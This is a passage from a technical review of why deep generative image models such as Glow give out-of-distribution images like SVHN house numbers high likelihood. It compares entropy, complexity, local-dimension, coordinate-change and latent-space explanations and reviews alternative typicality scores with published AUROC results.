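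*The SVHN Dataset Is Deceptive for Probabilistic Generative Models* reports that SVHN's test images seem to come from a simpler distribution than its training images, which makes a model's test score look too good. This slightly complicates how to read the 2.057 figure, but the bound still holds, because both SVHN figures come from the test images and the bound applies to whatever distribution produced them.

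A divergence of that size puts premise 2 on firmer ground than looking at samples did. Call the SVHN model's density $r$, and consider the set $A$ of all images that $r$ favours over the CIFAR-10 model $p$ by at least $t$ bits. Inside $A$, $p$ is at most $2^{-t}r$, and $r$ integrates to at most one, so

$$P(A) = \int_A p(x)\,dx \le 2^{-t}\int_A r(x)\,dx \le 2^{-t}$$

On average, the SVHN model gives house numbers a log-density 1,020 bits higher than the CIFAR-10 model does. Under the CIFAR-10 model, the set of all images with at least that advantage has a probability below $10^{-307}$. For an advantage of at least 100 bits, the limit is about $10^{-30}$. The published average does not show how much the advantage varies between images, but it would have to vary enormously for many house numbers to fall outside such improbable sets. The CIFAR-10 model therefore gives house numbers high density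 but almost no total probability, and this argument does not use the typical set.

Entropy may not explain the whole reversal. The cascaded diffusion model mentioned earlier reaches 2.35 BPD on CIFAR-10, so the entropy of CIFAR-10 can be no higher than that, and Glow's 3.464 BPD exceeds that entropy by at least 1.1 BPD. This excess is larger than the 1.075 BPD gap between the two data sets under Glow. On these numbers alone, photographs and house numbers could have equal entropy, with Glow coding the house numbers more efficiently. That seems unlikely given how the pictures look, but Caterini and Loaiza-Ganem ran no experiments. They leave measuring the two terms to future work, and entropy is hard to estimate in high dimensions.

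Their argument also concerns averages, while a detector usually has to judge one image. They therefore apply Chebyshev's inequality, which limits how often a quantity can stray far from its mean. If $\mu$ is the gap between the average log-likelihoods and $\sigma^2$ is the sum of the two variances, a random foreign image has a higher likelihood than a random in-distribution image with probability at least $1-\sigma^2/\mu^2$. The bound is loose. With a gap of 1.075 BPD and a standard deviation of 0.55 for both sets (a rough guess for CIFAR-10, used for SVHN too), it gives only 48%, whereas the measured share under Glow is about 94%. The bound also shows that the entropy account needs a mild version of premise 1, since the likelihoods must scatter less than the gap between the averages.

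### File size as a stand-in for entropy

Entropy is defined for a distribution, so a single image has none. The closest equivalent for one image is its complexity. In *Input complexity and out-of-distribution detection with likelihood-based generative models*, Serrà, Álvarez and colleagues (2019) estimate complexity by the size of the losslessly compressed file in bits per dimension. They tried three compressors (PNG, JPEG2000 and FLIF) on twelve data sets, two of them synthetic.

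For models trained on CIFAR-10, the correlation between compressed file size and log-likelihood was between −0.90 and −0.96 for both Glow and PixelCNN++ and for every compressor. For models trained on FashionMNIST, it was between −0.75 and −0.78. These correlations pool all the data sets, from plain colours to random pixels, and this wide range makes them stronger. Serrà and colleagues provided more convincing evidence with a controlled experiment. They averaged random pixels over larger and larger blocks, from single pixels up to one flat colour, and the log-likelihood rose at each step.

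The table shows AUROCs for Glow trained on CIFAR-10. The second column is based on PNG file size alone, with a larger file taken as a sign that the image is out-of-distribution. The score in the last column is the negative log-likelihood minus the image's compressed size under FLIF.

| Foreign images | Low likelihood | Large file | Likelihood corrected for size |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 0.001 | 0.000 | 1.000 |
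| SVHN | 0.083 | 0.077 | 0.950 |
| CIFAR-100 | 0.582 | 0.483 | 0.736 |
| CelebA | 0.621 | 0.414 | 0.863 |
| Traffic signs | 0.609 | 0.356 | 0.931 |
| Random pixels | 1.000 | 1.000 | 1.000 |

On house numbers, a file-size rule that uses no information about CIFAR-10 fails almost exactly as badly as Glow does. The faces and traffic signs, however, usually compress to smaller files than CIFAR-10 photographs, yet they usually get lower likelihoods. To the extent that file size measures entropy, this is the third case of the identity, in which the out-of-distribution set has less entropy but its divergence is large enough to outweigh the difference.

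The correction works for the reason the identity suggests. A compressor implicitly defines a probability $2^{-L(x)}$ for an image with a file of $L(x)$ bits, so the corrected score compares two models, the trained one and a generic one $r$. Caterini and Loaiza-Ganem point out that the entropy cancels from such a comparison on average:

$$\mathbb{E}_q[\log p(x)] - \mathbb{E}_q[\log r(x)] = \mathrm{KL}(q\,\|\,r) - \mathrm{KL}(q\,\|\,p)$$

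Removing the entropy should improve detection where entropy makes the likelihood misleading and worsen it where entropy happens to help, and it does. When a flow is trained on SVHN and the foreign images are CIFAR-10, the plain likelihood has an AUROC of 0.987 and the corrected score only 0.771, according to *A Geometric Explanation of the Likelihood OOD Detection Paradox* (Kamkari, Ross and colleagues, 2024). Wang and colleagues found a similar case among their artificial images. The foreign buses and vending machines were slightly more complex than the in-distribution blends, and with an autoregressive model the corrected score had an AUROC of 0.48, compared with 0.61 for the plain likelihood.

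The corrected score depends heavily on the compressor, because complexity here means an image's compressed size, which varies between compressors. With Glow trained on FashionMNIST, the corrected score on MNIST is 0.997 with FLIF, 0.841 with PNG and 0.493 with JPEG2000.

Low complexity does not fully explain high density. A model that treated every pixel value as equally likely would give a flat colour and random noise the same 8 BPD. Simple images get high density only under models that, like PNG, favour images whose neighbouring pixels are similar. The strong correlation between simplicity and density shows that a Glow trained on CIFAR-10 behaves to a large extent like a general-purpose image compressor, but not that a perfect model of CIFAR-10 would.

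### Where the simple images go inside a flow

Osada, Takahashi and Nishide (2024), in *Understanding Likelihood of Normalizing Flow and Image Complexity*, trained five kinds of flow on CIFAR-10 and tested them on two sets of images with controlled complexity. One set was pooled noise, as before, and the other was CIFAR-10 photographs that they had either smoothed or added noise to. In all ten combinations of model and image set, simpler images mapped closer to the centre of the latent space, where the Gaussian density is highest. In the three flows whose volume correction varies between images, simpler images also got a larger correction.

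Two of the five flows have a volume correction that is the same for every image. The problem persisted when Nalisnick and colleagues trained a constant-volume version of Glow, even though the house numbers' advantage in standard Glow came entirely from the volume correction.

Osada and colleagues use the inward pull to explain why typicality tests do badly in latent space. Under flows trained on CIFAR-10, SVHN's latent points gather around radius 55.4, where in-distribution points are expected to lie. The paper suggests that SVHN images should land far outside this radius because they are out-of-distribution, that their simplicity draws them inward, and that the two effects happen to cancel. The inward pull is well supported, but the cancellation is a conjecture, because nobody can observe where SVHN images would have landed had they been less simple, and the inequality behind it has been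 derived analytically only for images that follow a diagonal Gaussian.

### A plain Gaussian, and what added noise proves

The multivariate Gaussian that Wang and colleagues fitted to CIFAR-10 pixels, which fails on SVHN as the deep models do, is simple enough to show why. Its average negative log-likelihood on a foreign set is a constant plus half of

$$\mathbb{E}_q\big[(x-\mu)^\top \Sigma^{-1}(x-\mu)\big]$$

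where $\mu$ and $\Sigma$ are the mean and covariance of the training images. For the training images this expectation equals the number of dimensions, 3,072. A foreign set scores lower if it varies less than photographs do in the directions that $\Sigma^{-1}$ weights most heavily, which are those in which photographs themselves hardly vary. In photographs these are mostly differences between neighbouring pixels, so a set of smooth pictures will do well.

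Wang and colleagues take the Gaussian's failure as evidence for typicality, but it fits the entropy account just as well. In a Gaussian, the images with too little variation are the ones that lie in the dense core inside the typical shell, so the two accounts describe the same images.

Two papers of February 2026 test the entropy account in other ways. In the first, Kim and Yoon (2026), in *Mitigating the Likelihood Paradox in Flow-based OOD Detection*, added Gaussian noise to the SVHN images only and scored them with Glows trained on CIFAR-10 and CelebA. The AUROC of the plain likelihood rose steadily with the noise and approached 1 once its standard deviation $\sigma$ passed about 0.01. They explain this with a theorem. In bits per dimension, the noisy images $q'$ satisfy

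$$\frac{H[q']}{D} \ge \frac{1}{2}\log_2\!\left(2^{2H[q]/D} + 2\pi e\,\sigma^2\right)$$

and the average BPD under any model is at least the entropy.

Their experiment changes the images instead of only comparing data sets, but it is weaker evidence than this suggests, because the outcome follows from the theorem almost without reference to house numbers. If pixel values run from 0 to 1, noise of 0.01 is 2.55 grey levels, and the noise alone has an entropy of 3.40 BPD. The 2018 Glow model gives CIFAR-10 test images 3.464 BPD. At a noise level of about 0.0105, the noisy pictures must therefore have a lower average likelihood than the CIFAR-10 images, whatever the model has learned. The experiment confirms the identity, but it can't show that low entropy gave the clean house numbers their density, because the noise also changes their divergence from the model, and the theorem uses only the fact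 that the divergence is not negative.

Kim and Yoon also built a detector in which a separate pretrained network sets how much noise is added to each image, with more for images unlike the training set. It worked about as well when they gave the flow only the noise. In that version, the likelihood measures the strength of the noise, and the pretrained network identifies which images are unlike the training set.

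*Why Does Counterintuitive Likelihood Behavior Rarely Emerge in Tabular Anomaly Detection?* (Kim, Phee and Yoon, 2026) compares flows with 13 other detectors on 47 tabular data sets. The flow's plain likelihood had the best average AUROC, 0.8575, against 0.8363 for the runner-up. Kim et al. attribute this to two differences from images. Most of the tables have fewer than 100 columns, and the columns are less strongly correlated than neighbouring pixels.

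Both points fit the identity. If components are nearly independent, the same entropy gap per dimension would be nearly eight times smaller relative to the scatter in log density with 50 dimensions than with 3,072. Weak correlations also limit how much more predictable an out-of-distribution set can be than the training set. Neither point distinguishes the entropy explanation from the typicality explanation, though, because the gap between a Gaussian's dense center and its typical set also shrinks in low dimensions.

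How rare the failure is depends on the definition. Kim and colleagues count a failure only if enough other detectors beat the flow and every one that does wins by more than a set margin. On a data set called yeast, the flow's AUROC was below 0.5, meaning that the anomaly had the higher likelihood in most pairs of an anomaly and a normal example. This didn't count as a failure because only 7 of the 13 other detectors did better, one of them by just 0.0002. Most of the 13 also scored below 0.5. The definition sensibly excludes cases where every detector does badly, but it doesn't test whether anomalies get higher likelihoods.

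### Fewer directions to vary in

Kamkari and colleagues use geometry to explain how images can have high density but low probability. Images fill only a thin part of pixel space. An image's local intrinsic dimension is the number of independent directions in which it can change while staying in that part. A digit on a plain background has fewer such directions than a photograph of a forest.

One toy model is a mixture of two distant Gaussians in three dimensions. The in-distribution Gaussian has standard deviation $\sigma$ in two directions and a tiny $\varepsilon$ in the third, so it is shaped like a disc. The out-of-distribution Gaussian has $\sigma$ in one direction and $\varepsilon$ in the other two, so it is shaped like a needle, and the model gives it a tiny share $\delta$ of the probability. The needle's peak density is higher than the disc's when $\varepsilon$ is smaller than about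 $\sigma\delta$. With $\sigma = 1$, $\delta = 10^{-6}$ and $\varepsilon = 10^{-7}$, the needle's peak is ten times as dense as the disc's, but the model samples from the needle only once in a million draws on average.

Each lost direction shrinks the occupied volume by a factor of $\sigma/\varepsilon$. If that factor is ten, house numbers would need about 1,000 fewer directions than photographs, out of 3,072, to cancel their density advantage of 3,300 bits. With even fewer directions, they would have less total probability than the photographs. As with the entropy identity, the failure can occur only when the foreign images are simpler than the training images. If they had more directions to vary in, their high density would come with a large volume, and the model would generate them.

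To test the idea, Kamkari and colleagues estimated the local dimension from the trained model itself. For a flow, they count the directions in latent space along which a small step noticeably changes the image. Their detector flags an image if its likelihood is low, or if its likelihood is high but its local dimension is low. For a flow trained on CIFAR-10 and tested on SVHN, adding the dimension raised the AUROC from 0.063 with likelihood alone to 0.936. A diffusion model on the same datasets improved from 0.064 to 0.944, and a flow trained on FashionMNIST and tested on MNIST improved from 0.073 to 0.951. The gain was smaller for a flow trained on CIFAR-10 and tested on CelebA, from 0.391 to 0.655.

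These AUROCs are somewhat inflated. The detector has two thresholds, and the reported curve uses the best pair at every false-alarm rate, which can't be chosen without knowing the out-of-distribution images. The combined AUROC also can't fall below that of the likelihood alone, because the dimension threshold can always be set low enough to have no effect. Still, the jump from 0.063 to 0.936 is too large to be an artefact of this choice, and it shows that images of house numbers have a low local dimension for their likelihood.

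An image with high density and low local dimension is not necessarily out of distribution. Guth and colleagues found this combination in ImageNet itself, in ordinary pictures of small objects on blank backgrounds. A detector that looks for the combination would tend to flag these pictures. The class as a whole can still have a good deal of probability, even if there is little around each picture.

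### What survives of the typical set hypothesis

The typical set hypothesis claims that out-of-distribution images lie outside a model's typical set, and that a test for typicality can therefore detect them. Competing explanations have different implications for each claim.

| Account | What it keeps | What it drops |
|---|---|---|
| Entropy (Caterini and Loaiza-Ganem) | Foreign images can have high likelihood even under a perfect model | The typicality test, which allows for the entropy of the training data but not of the incoming data |
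| Complexity (Serrà and colleagues; Osada and colleagues) | High likelihood is no sign that an image is familiar | The typical set as the cause, and distance from the average likelihood as the score |
| Local dimension (Kamkari and colleagues) | High density with almost no probability, as in premise 2 | The typical set as the criterion, and an accurate density on house numbers, as in premise 5 |

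On all three accounts, house numbers have atypical likelihoods under the CIFAR-10 model, consistent with premise 3 for batches, but this is a by-product of their simplicity. If they had been somewhat more complex, or somewhat further from the model, their likelihoods would have been typical even though they would have been just as out-of-distribution.

The accounts disagree about whether CIFAR-10's true distribution gives house numbers any density at all. By the entropy identity, a perfect model can give house numbers a nonzero likelihood only if the true distribution does, because otherwise the divergence is infinite. Caterini and Loaiza-Ganem concede this, and add that since nobody observes likelihoods of zero, poor fit may be part of the problem. Kamkari and colleagues find it extremely plausible that no image belongs to both data sets. Glow's divergence on SVHN is at most 2.389 BPD, since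 stored images cannot have negative entropy. If the true density of house numbers is zero, Glow's finite divergence is an error, however little probability Glow gives them.

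## Other ways to measure typicality

Premise 4 depends on the model's likelihood being the right measure of typicality. The uniformly brightened grey image is a reason to doubt this, because it has a typical log-density even though the Gaussian practically never generates it. Researchers have tried several other measures on real images, including an image's position in a flow's latent space, the pattern of a model's prediction errors and the slope of the log-density.

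### The typical set depends on the coordinates

Density is probability per unit of volume, so it depends on how one measures volume. Le Lan and Dinh (2020), in *Perfect Density Models Cannot Guarantee Anomaly Detection*, consider what happens when someone rewrites every image in new coordinates using an invertible function $f$, which loses no information. The density of the rewritten image is

$$p_{f(X)}(f(x)) = \frac{p_X(x)}{J_f(x)}$$

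where $J_f(x)$ is the factor by which $f$ stretches volume near $x$. The density falls where $f$ spreads points apart and rises where it squeezes them together.

The entropy changes too, by the average of $\log J_f$. The gap between an image's negative log-density and the entropy, which decides membership of the typical set, therefore changes by

$$\log J_f(x) - \mathbb{E}[\log J_f(X)]$$

If $f$ scales volume equally everywhere, as halving every pixel value does, this is zero and the typical set still contains the same images. Otherwise, images can enter or leave the set.

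Ordinary image files already use such a function, since they store roughly the light intensity raised to the power 1/2.2. If one photograph has a quarter of the light of another at every pixel, switching from light intensities to stored values changes the difference between their log-densities by $2 \times (1 - 1/2.2)$, or 1.09 bits per dimension, even if the model is perfect in both cases. That is slightly more than the house numbers' advantage under Glow, which is 1.075 bits per dimension.

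The Gaussian's density is highest at the centre in Cartesian coordinates, but this also depends on the choice of coordinates. In spherical coordinates, which describe each point by its distance $r$ from the centre and a set of angles, the density contains the factor $r^{D-1}e^{-r^2/2}$. It is therefore zero at the centre and, in any fixed direction, peaks at a radius of about 55.4 in 3,072 dimensions. The probability of landing near the centre is the same in both coordinate systems.

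Le Lan and Dinh go further, using a map that makes the density constant. The map replaces each pixel value with the probability, given the earlier pixels, of a value no higher than that one. An autoregressive model supplies these conditional probabilities. In the new coordinates the data are uniform over a unit cube, so every point has a density of 1, the entropy is zero, and every possible batch passes the typicality test.

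They also prove that changing a single coordinate can impose almost any ranking. Choose a continuous score $s(x)$ that stays above some positive number, leave the first $D-1$ coordinates alone, and replace the last one by

$$\int_0^{x_D} \frac{p_X(x_1,\dots,x_{D-1},t)}{s(x_1,\dots,x_{D-1},t)}\,dt$$

This stretches volume by $p_X/s$, so the new density is the old one divided by that factor, which is $s$. For example, suppose a ball of ordinary images holds less than half the probability, and the score is 0.1 inside it and 1 outside, with a smooth transition between them. A density threshold and the single-image typicality test will then both rank the ordinary images in the ball as more foreign than the foreign images outside it.

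Le Lan and Dinh propose that, with unlimited data and a perfect model, a method's judgment of whether an image is out-of-distribution should not depend on the coordinates used to represent the image. Both methods violate this principle, but a perfect classifier satisfies it because a picture of a frog still shows a frog in any file format.

One objection is that nobody distorts images to confuse a detector. Le Lan and Dinh reply that cameras, film, processing and downsampling already distort images in ways that nobody chose with detection in mind. A better objection is that stored images take discrete values, and relabelling the 256 pixel levels does not change the probability of any file. Le Lan and Dinh concede that an invertible change of coordinates preserves probabilities, but point out that somebody still has to decide how to divide up the space.

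They illustrate the problem with 15,625 randomly generated pixels. Most are shades of black, a few are white and fewer still are a particular dark grey. The blacks occupy a region of colour space 1,000 times larger than the white, but both have a density of about $10^{-3}$, compared with $10^{-4}$ for the grey. The white pixels stand out to the eye, but a density threshold and the typicality test flag only the grey ones. However, the example also gives some support to flagging the grey pixels, because they are ten times rarer than the white ones.

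The argument counts against premise 4 but does not affect premise 2. Changing coordinates does not change the probability of a region. It also does not change the ratio of two densities at the same point, because the stretching factor cancels. The bound that gave house numbers almost no probability under the CIFAR-10 model used such a ratio, so it holds in any coordinates.

### The two terms of a flow's likelihood

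A flow is itself a change of coordinates, from pixels to latent space. Its log-likelihood is

$$\log p(x) = \log p_Z(f(x)) + \log J_f(x)$$

The first term is the latent density. The second is the volume term, which gave images of house numbers higher likelihoods than CIFAR-10 images in the Glow model that Nalisnick and colleagues trained on CIFAR-10.

The latent term cannot account for the house numbers' whole advantage of 1.075 BPD, because a Gaussian's log-density is only 0.72 BPD higher at its centre than at an average sample. Even if every house number sat exactly at the centre, at least 0.35 BPD would have to come from the volume term.

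This limit holds only if the latent distribution is one fixed Gaussian for all images. Nalisnick and colleagues used a mean of zero and a variance of one in every experiment. A flow that predicted the variance of some latent values from others would not have this limit.

It also assumes that photographs land near radius 55.4. Choi, Jang and Alemi (2018), in *WAIC, but Why?*, found average latent radii between 42 and 54 for CIFAR-10, SVHN and CelebA in their own Glow models trained on CIFAR-10. The limit is half the photographs' mean squared radius, so radii in that range lower it to between 0.41 and 0.68 BPD. For the latent term alone to explain 1.075 BPD, photographs would have to lie at a radius of about 68.

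A constant-volume Glow behaves differently. Its volume term is the same for every image, so if house numbers get a higher average likelihood, they must lie nearer the latent centre on average. Nalisnick and colleagues derived an approximate formula for this case by expanding the log-likelihood around the mean image, which they took to be the same for both data sets. The average log-likelihood of SVHN minus that of CIFAR-10 comes to roughly

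$$\frac{1}{2\sigma^2}\left(12.3\,\alpha_1^2 + 6.5\,\alpha_2^2 + 14.5\,\alpha_3^2\right)$$

The three numbers measure how much more CIFAR-10 varies than SVHN in each colour channel, summed over all pixels. The $\alpha$ values depend on the network's weights, and $\sigma^2$ is the variance of the latent Gaussian. Since the squares cannot be negative, the formula predicts an advantage for SVHN whatever the weights.

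They concluded that SVHN "sits inside of" CIFAR-10, with roughly the same mean and a smaller variance. As a check, they moved pixel values towards mid-grey, which raised the likelihood of both data sets. They call the approximation crude. The final formula uses only the variance of each pixel value and leaves out correlations between pixels.

A constant-volume flow comes close to the original picture of a dense core inside a shell, but it is a poor model of photographs. Its samples have Gaussian latent points and its volume term is constant, so the samples' log-likelihoods have a standard deviation of only 39 nats. If the likelihoods of photographs spread as widely as Guth and colleagues measured, no constant-volume flow with a Gaussian latent space can match the distribution of photographs.

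### Distance from the latent shell

The annulus test measures how far an image's latent point lies from the sphere of radius $\sqrt{D}$. It seems to restore concentration, because photographs have widely scattered likelihoods, but a perfect flow would put nearly all of their latent points within about two units of the sphere, whose radius here is 55.4.

Nalisnick and colleagues ran a version of the test with thresholds set using validation images, as in their likelihood-based test. The table gives the share of batches each test flagged.

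| Glow trained on | Batches from | Annulus, M = 2 | Annulus, M = 10 | Annulus, M = 25 | Likelihood, M = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | SVHN | 9% | 19% | 35% | 42% |
| CIFAR-10 | ImageNet | 87% | 100% | 100% | 64% |
| ImageNet | SVHN | 0% | 2% | 16% | 78% |
| ImageNet | CIFAR-10 | 3% | 15% | 57% | 2% |
| FashionMNIST | MNIST | 0% | 0% | 0% | 14% |
| FashionMNIST | NotMNIST | 96% | 100% | 100% | 8% |

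The annulus test misses most batches of house numbers, even with 25 images per batch, and it never flags handwritten digits. Its false-alarm rate for these models is between 1% and 4%, so digits pass more often than the clothing the model trained on. But it flags 96% of two-image batches of letters, compared with 8% for the likelihood-based test. Small batches of letters therefore have unremarkable likelihoods but very unusual latent positions, while the reverse is true of digits.

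Nalisnick and colleagues found the failure on digits surprising because the two tests are closely related. They suggest that a flow may not make the latent points truly Gaussian, and that the likelihood includes information from the volume term that the annulus test discards. For house numbers, the difference is in the volume term.

A proof by Le Lan and Dinh gives another reason to expect erratic results. For any positive density on a convex region of two or more dimensions, and any two points inside it, they show that some continuous invertible map swaps the densities of the two points and leaves the overall distribution unchanged. The map makes the distribution uniform, rotates a small area so that the two points change places, and then undoes the first step.

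Two flows can both turn photographs into exactly Gaussian latent samples while one puts a given image at the centre of the Gaussian and the other puts it in the shell. Both give the image the same likelihood in pixel coordinates but divide it differently between the latent and volume terms. The data determine only the total likelihood, so an image's latent position partly reflects the particular flow and how its training went.

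Published measurements disagree on whether the latent points of house numbers lie inside the CIFAR-10 shell. Choi and colleagues write that they do, but they infer this from the house numbers' higher likelihoods. That inference is valid for a constant-volume flow but not for theirs, whose volume term varies. In the histograms from Nalisnick and colleagues, the house numbers lie slightly further out than the CIFAR-10 photographs.

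Choi and colleagues also used a Glow model trained on CIFAR-10 to score single images by their distance from the sphere of radius 55.4. The AUROC was 0.744 for SVHN, 0.229 for CelebA and 0.123 for small ImageNet images, so CelebA and ImageNet images were usually nearer the sphere than CIFAR-10 images were. The other group's Glow must have placed ImageNet images further from the sphere, since the group's annulus test detected them easily.

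### A score that should not have worked

Choi and colleagues had a different reason for doubting that typicality is the crucial factor. They trained five Glow models from different starting weights and scored each image by

$$\mathrm{WAIC}(x) = \mathbb{E}_\theta[\log p_\theta(x)] - \mathrm{Var}_\theta[\log p_\theta(x)]$$

the average log-likelihood over the models minus the variance between them. The name stands for the Watanabe–Akaike information criterion, which statisticians use to estimate how well a model will fit new data. A low score marks an image as foreign.

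This score should not detect out-of-distribution images in a dense core. When Choi and colleagues fitted a set of Gaussians to Gaussian samples, the score was highest at the centre and fell steadily with distance, just as the likelihood does. Yet on SVHN house numbers it reached an AUROC of 1.00, compared with 0.075 for the likelihood of a single model. They concluded that it was "premature" to blame typicality alone for the likelihood's failure on house numbers, and suggested that the likelihoods of these images depend heavily on a model's starting weights and settings.

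Other groups could not reproduce the result. Nalisnick and colleagues also used five Glow models, and every SVHN score overlapped with the CIFAR-10 scores or was higher. They tried Choi and colleagues' training algorithm and early stopping, but neither made a difference. With VAEs, Wang and colleagues got an AUROC of 0.14 on SVHN, and they cite a third group that saw the same failure with autoregressive models. The score is therefore weak evidence against typicality, though its failure is not evidence for typicality.

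### Residuals that should be white noise

Wang and colleagues look at the order of the values within an image, which a single likelihood hides. They start from the idea that a good model of photographs should leave no pattern in its prediction errors. Their test works as follows:

1. Treat the image as a sequence of 3,072 values and predict each value from the ones before it.
2. Subtract the prediction from the actual value and divide by the typical size of the error at that position. Call the results residuals, $T_1, \dots, T_D$.
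3. Measure how strongly residuals $l$ places apart are correlated: $\hat\rho_l = \frac{1}{D-l}\sum_t T_t T_{t+l}$.
4. Add up the squares over a set of distances $l$, giving $Q = D\sum_l \hat\rho_l^2$, and treat a large $Q$ as a sign of a foreign image.

For in-distribution images and a perfect predictor, the residuals are white noise, with equal variance and no correlation with one another. If an early error helped to predict a later one, the predictor would already have used it. Being white noise is a weaker requirement than independence, and it needs only the average of each predicted distribution to be right. Wang and colleagues therefore expect the test to be less affected by model errors than a test based on the full density.

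They give an example of a sequence that the annulus test cannot detect. The first two residuals are the coordinates of a random point on a circle of radius $\sqrt 2$, for example roughly 1.2 and 0.75, and the rest of the sequence repeats them: 1.2, 0.75, 1.2, 0.75 and so on. The average square is exactly 1 for any point on the circle, so the sequence lies at the typical radius of a Gaussian. But residuals two places apart are identical, so the white-noise test rejects the sequence.

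The test also benefits from high dimension. It uses only the 12 distances that are multiples of 96, up to 1,200, which compare a pixel with others in the same column. If the residuals are independent and Gaussian, $Q$ averages about 12 with a standard deviation of about 5. A correlation of 0.1 at one of the distances adds about 31 to that average.

The table shows AUROCs on single images, first for the two-sided likelihood score and then for the white-noise test. The first data set in each column is the training set.

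| Model | CIFAR-10 / SVHN | CIFAR-10 / CelebA | TinyImageNet / CIFAR-10 | TinyImageNet / SVHN | CIFAR-10 / filtered CIFAR-100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Autoregressive | 0.69 → 0.83 | 0.77 → 0.97 | 0.55 → 0.85 | 0.93 → 0.62 | 0.57 → 0.58 |
| VAE, code of 64 | 0.81 → 0.67 | 0.47 → 0.64 | 0.51 → 0.92 | 0.87 → 0.99 | 0.55 → 0.84 |
| VAE, code of 512 | 0.85 → 0.88 | 0.61 → 0.61 | 0.59 → 0.94 | 0.90 → 0.99 | 0.58 → 0.80 |
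| Gaussian | 0.76 → 0.95 | 0.69 → 0.67 | 0.64 → 0.92 | 0.81 → 0.99 | 0.59 → 0.60 |

The TinyImageNet / CIFAR-10 column is the clearest evidence against premise 4. The two-sided likelihood score does little better than guessing there, but the residuals separate the two sets under every model. On filtered CIFAR-100, the test with the smaller VAE separates images of flowers and furniture from CIFAR-10 with an AUROC of 0.84, even though those images have typical likelihoods. In the VAE versions of the test, the residuals come from a linear predictor that Wang and colleagues fitted to the VAE's reconstruction errors.

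On house numbers, however, the white-noise test does worse than the likelihood with the smaller VAE, and much worse with the autoregressive model trained on TinyImageNet. On the artificial pairs built with BigGAN, it no longer consistently beats the other scores.

The linear predictor that corresponds to the plain Gaussian scores 0.95 on SVHN, against 0.83 for the deep autoregressive model, even though a linear predictor cannot recognize objects such as trucks. Wang and colleagues conclude that simple correlations between pixels are enough to tell many of the standard data sets apart, so success on them does not show that a model has learned what the pictures depict.

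The choice of distances also relies on knowledge of the out-of-distribution images. Wang and colleagues kept only vertical neighbours because they expected natural images to leave structure there and only noise at most other distances. Plots of the residuals for images of house numbers were consistent with this. An image whose unexplained structure ran only horizontally would therefore pass the test.

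### The slope of the log-density

A high but narrow peak has steep sides and holds little probability. This suggests using the size of the slope as an estimate of how much probability lies around an image:

$$\left\|\frac{\partial \log p(x)}{\partial x}\right\|$$

In *Can Your Generative Model Detect Out-of-Distribution Covariate Shift?*, Viviers, Valiuddin and colleagues (2024) call this measure "approximate mass" and credit it to Grathwohl and colleagues. They report that it detects foreign images better than other scores on various benchmarks, despite criticism of the typical set hypothesis behind it.

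For a standard Gaussian, the slope at $x$ has size $\|x\|$, so it is about 55.4 at samples and zero at the centre. A rule that flags only steep slopes would accept the centre as the most familiar point. A two-sided rule would be identical to the annulus test, so it would also accept the repeating sequence and the uniformly brightened grey image.

When regions differ in width, the slope gives information about local volume that the likelihood alone does not. In the mixture of two Gaussians, samples from the narrower group have slopes of about 111, twice those of the wider group, because the density around them changes faster. But both groups are in-distribution, so neither a steep slope nor a high likelihood proves that a sample is out-of-distribution.

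Nalisnick and colleagues got similarly mixed results from slope-based tests with PixelCNN. The tests did better than the likelihood on letters and worse on digits. The slope also depends on the choice of coordinates, and it is zero for every image in coordinates that make the density constant.

### Coarse features, and what counts as foreign

Another option is to test whether an image's broad features are typical, ignoring fine detail. Choi and colleagues tried a version of this with VAEs. A VAE's likelihood combines the pixel reconstruction error with the rate, which measures how much information the image's hidden code carries. The reconstruction error makes up most of the total. A VAE trained on clothing had similar reconstruction errors on clothing and handwritten digits, although the reconstructed digits were barely recognisable.

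As a result, the likelihood separated digits from clothing with an AUROC of only 0.423, while the rate reached 0.871. On Omniglot, a collection of handwritten characters, the AUROCs were 0.568 and 0.832. The digits look unusual only when the score is based on the code rather than on every pixel. But the rate was worse than the likelihood at detecting upside-down clothing, with an AUROC of 0.586 against 0.668.

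The likelihood from a Glow model trained on CIFAR-10 barely distinguishes upside-down CIFAR-10 images from upright ones, with an AUROC of 0.506, presumably because flipping leaves the texture much the same. A detector that uses a classifier trained on the CIFAR-10 labels reaches 0.842. The classifier learns which features matter from the labels, which Glow doesn't use.

Features from a classifier can also miss what makes an image unusual. Choi and colleagues imagine a classifier that solves its task perfectly by looking only at the first pixel of each image. Every image with an ordinary first pixel would then have typical features. Better features would not remove the problem that Le Lan and Dinh describe. Even with a short list of meaningful features, stretching one of them can reverse which images have high density without losing any information.

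Each measure therefore has its own typical set, and an image can lie inside one and outside another. The choice of measure depends partly on what counts as out-of-distribution. Wang and colleagues built test sets in which the subject changes while background and texture stay similar. Viviers and colleagues wanted to detect changes in noise, lighting or camera when the subject stays the same, so they would count a blurred photograph of a frog as out-of-distribution, but not necessarily a sharp photograph of a sofa. To do this, they trained a flow on the fine detail of an image given its coarse structure and combined its log-likelihood with the slope.

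Le Lan and Dinh recommend making the choice explicit by comparing the in-distribution density with a second density that describes the expected foreign images. The ratio of the two does not depend on the coordinates, but the result depends on how well someone guesses the second density. Bishop's threshold on the likelihood alone also amounts to a guess that foreign images are spread evenly over pixel space, where almost every image looks like static.

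## Whether the model's density is wrong

These scores rely on a trained model's output for images unlike any it saw in training. Premise 5 likewise assumes that Glow's high density on house numbers is accurate. Zhang and colleagues think it is not. In their view, either house numbers really do have a high density under the distribution behind CIFAR-10, or only the models give them one, through estimation error. Much of their case for estimation error works out what the first explanation would imply.

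### If the supports overlap

The typical set hypothesis requires house numbers to lie in the support of the CIFAR-10 distribution, and Zhang and colleagues prove that no test can then separate the two perfectly. If both distributions can produce an image, a test that accepts it will sometimes accept a house number, and a test that rejects it will sometimes reject a CIFAR-10 image. They count this against the hypothesis, and it would indeed be odd if even the best possible detector had to confuse frogs with house numbers.

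Overlapping supports rule out a perfect test, but they still allow one with an error rate too small to measure. The two Gaussians in the earlier mixture, with standard deviations of 1 and 1/2 in 3,072 dimensions, both give positive density to every point, yet a test that looks only at the distance from the centre confuses them less than once in $10^{148}$ samples. The house numbers may be a similar case. A test that flagged exactly the images that the SVHN model favours over the CIFAR-10 model by at least 100 bits would flag at most about one in $10^{30}$ of the CIFAR-10 model's own samples.

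The proof also has a gap for continuous data. The distribution $R$ from the same paper lies inside the support of the Gaussian $P$, but a test can still separate the two perfectly, because $P$ assigns zero probability to the diagonal on which $R$ lies. The result holds for stored images, which are discrete.

### A worse model that detects better

The next consequence is stranger. If the supports overlap, a wrong model can be a better detector than the true distribution. Zhang and colleagues show this by building a model $p_\theta$ from the in-distribution density $p$ and a foreign density $q$ that is positive everywhere:

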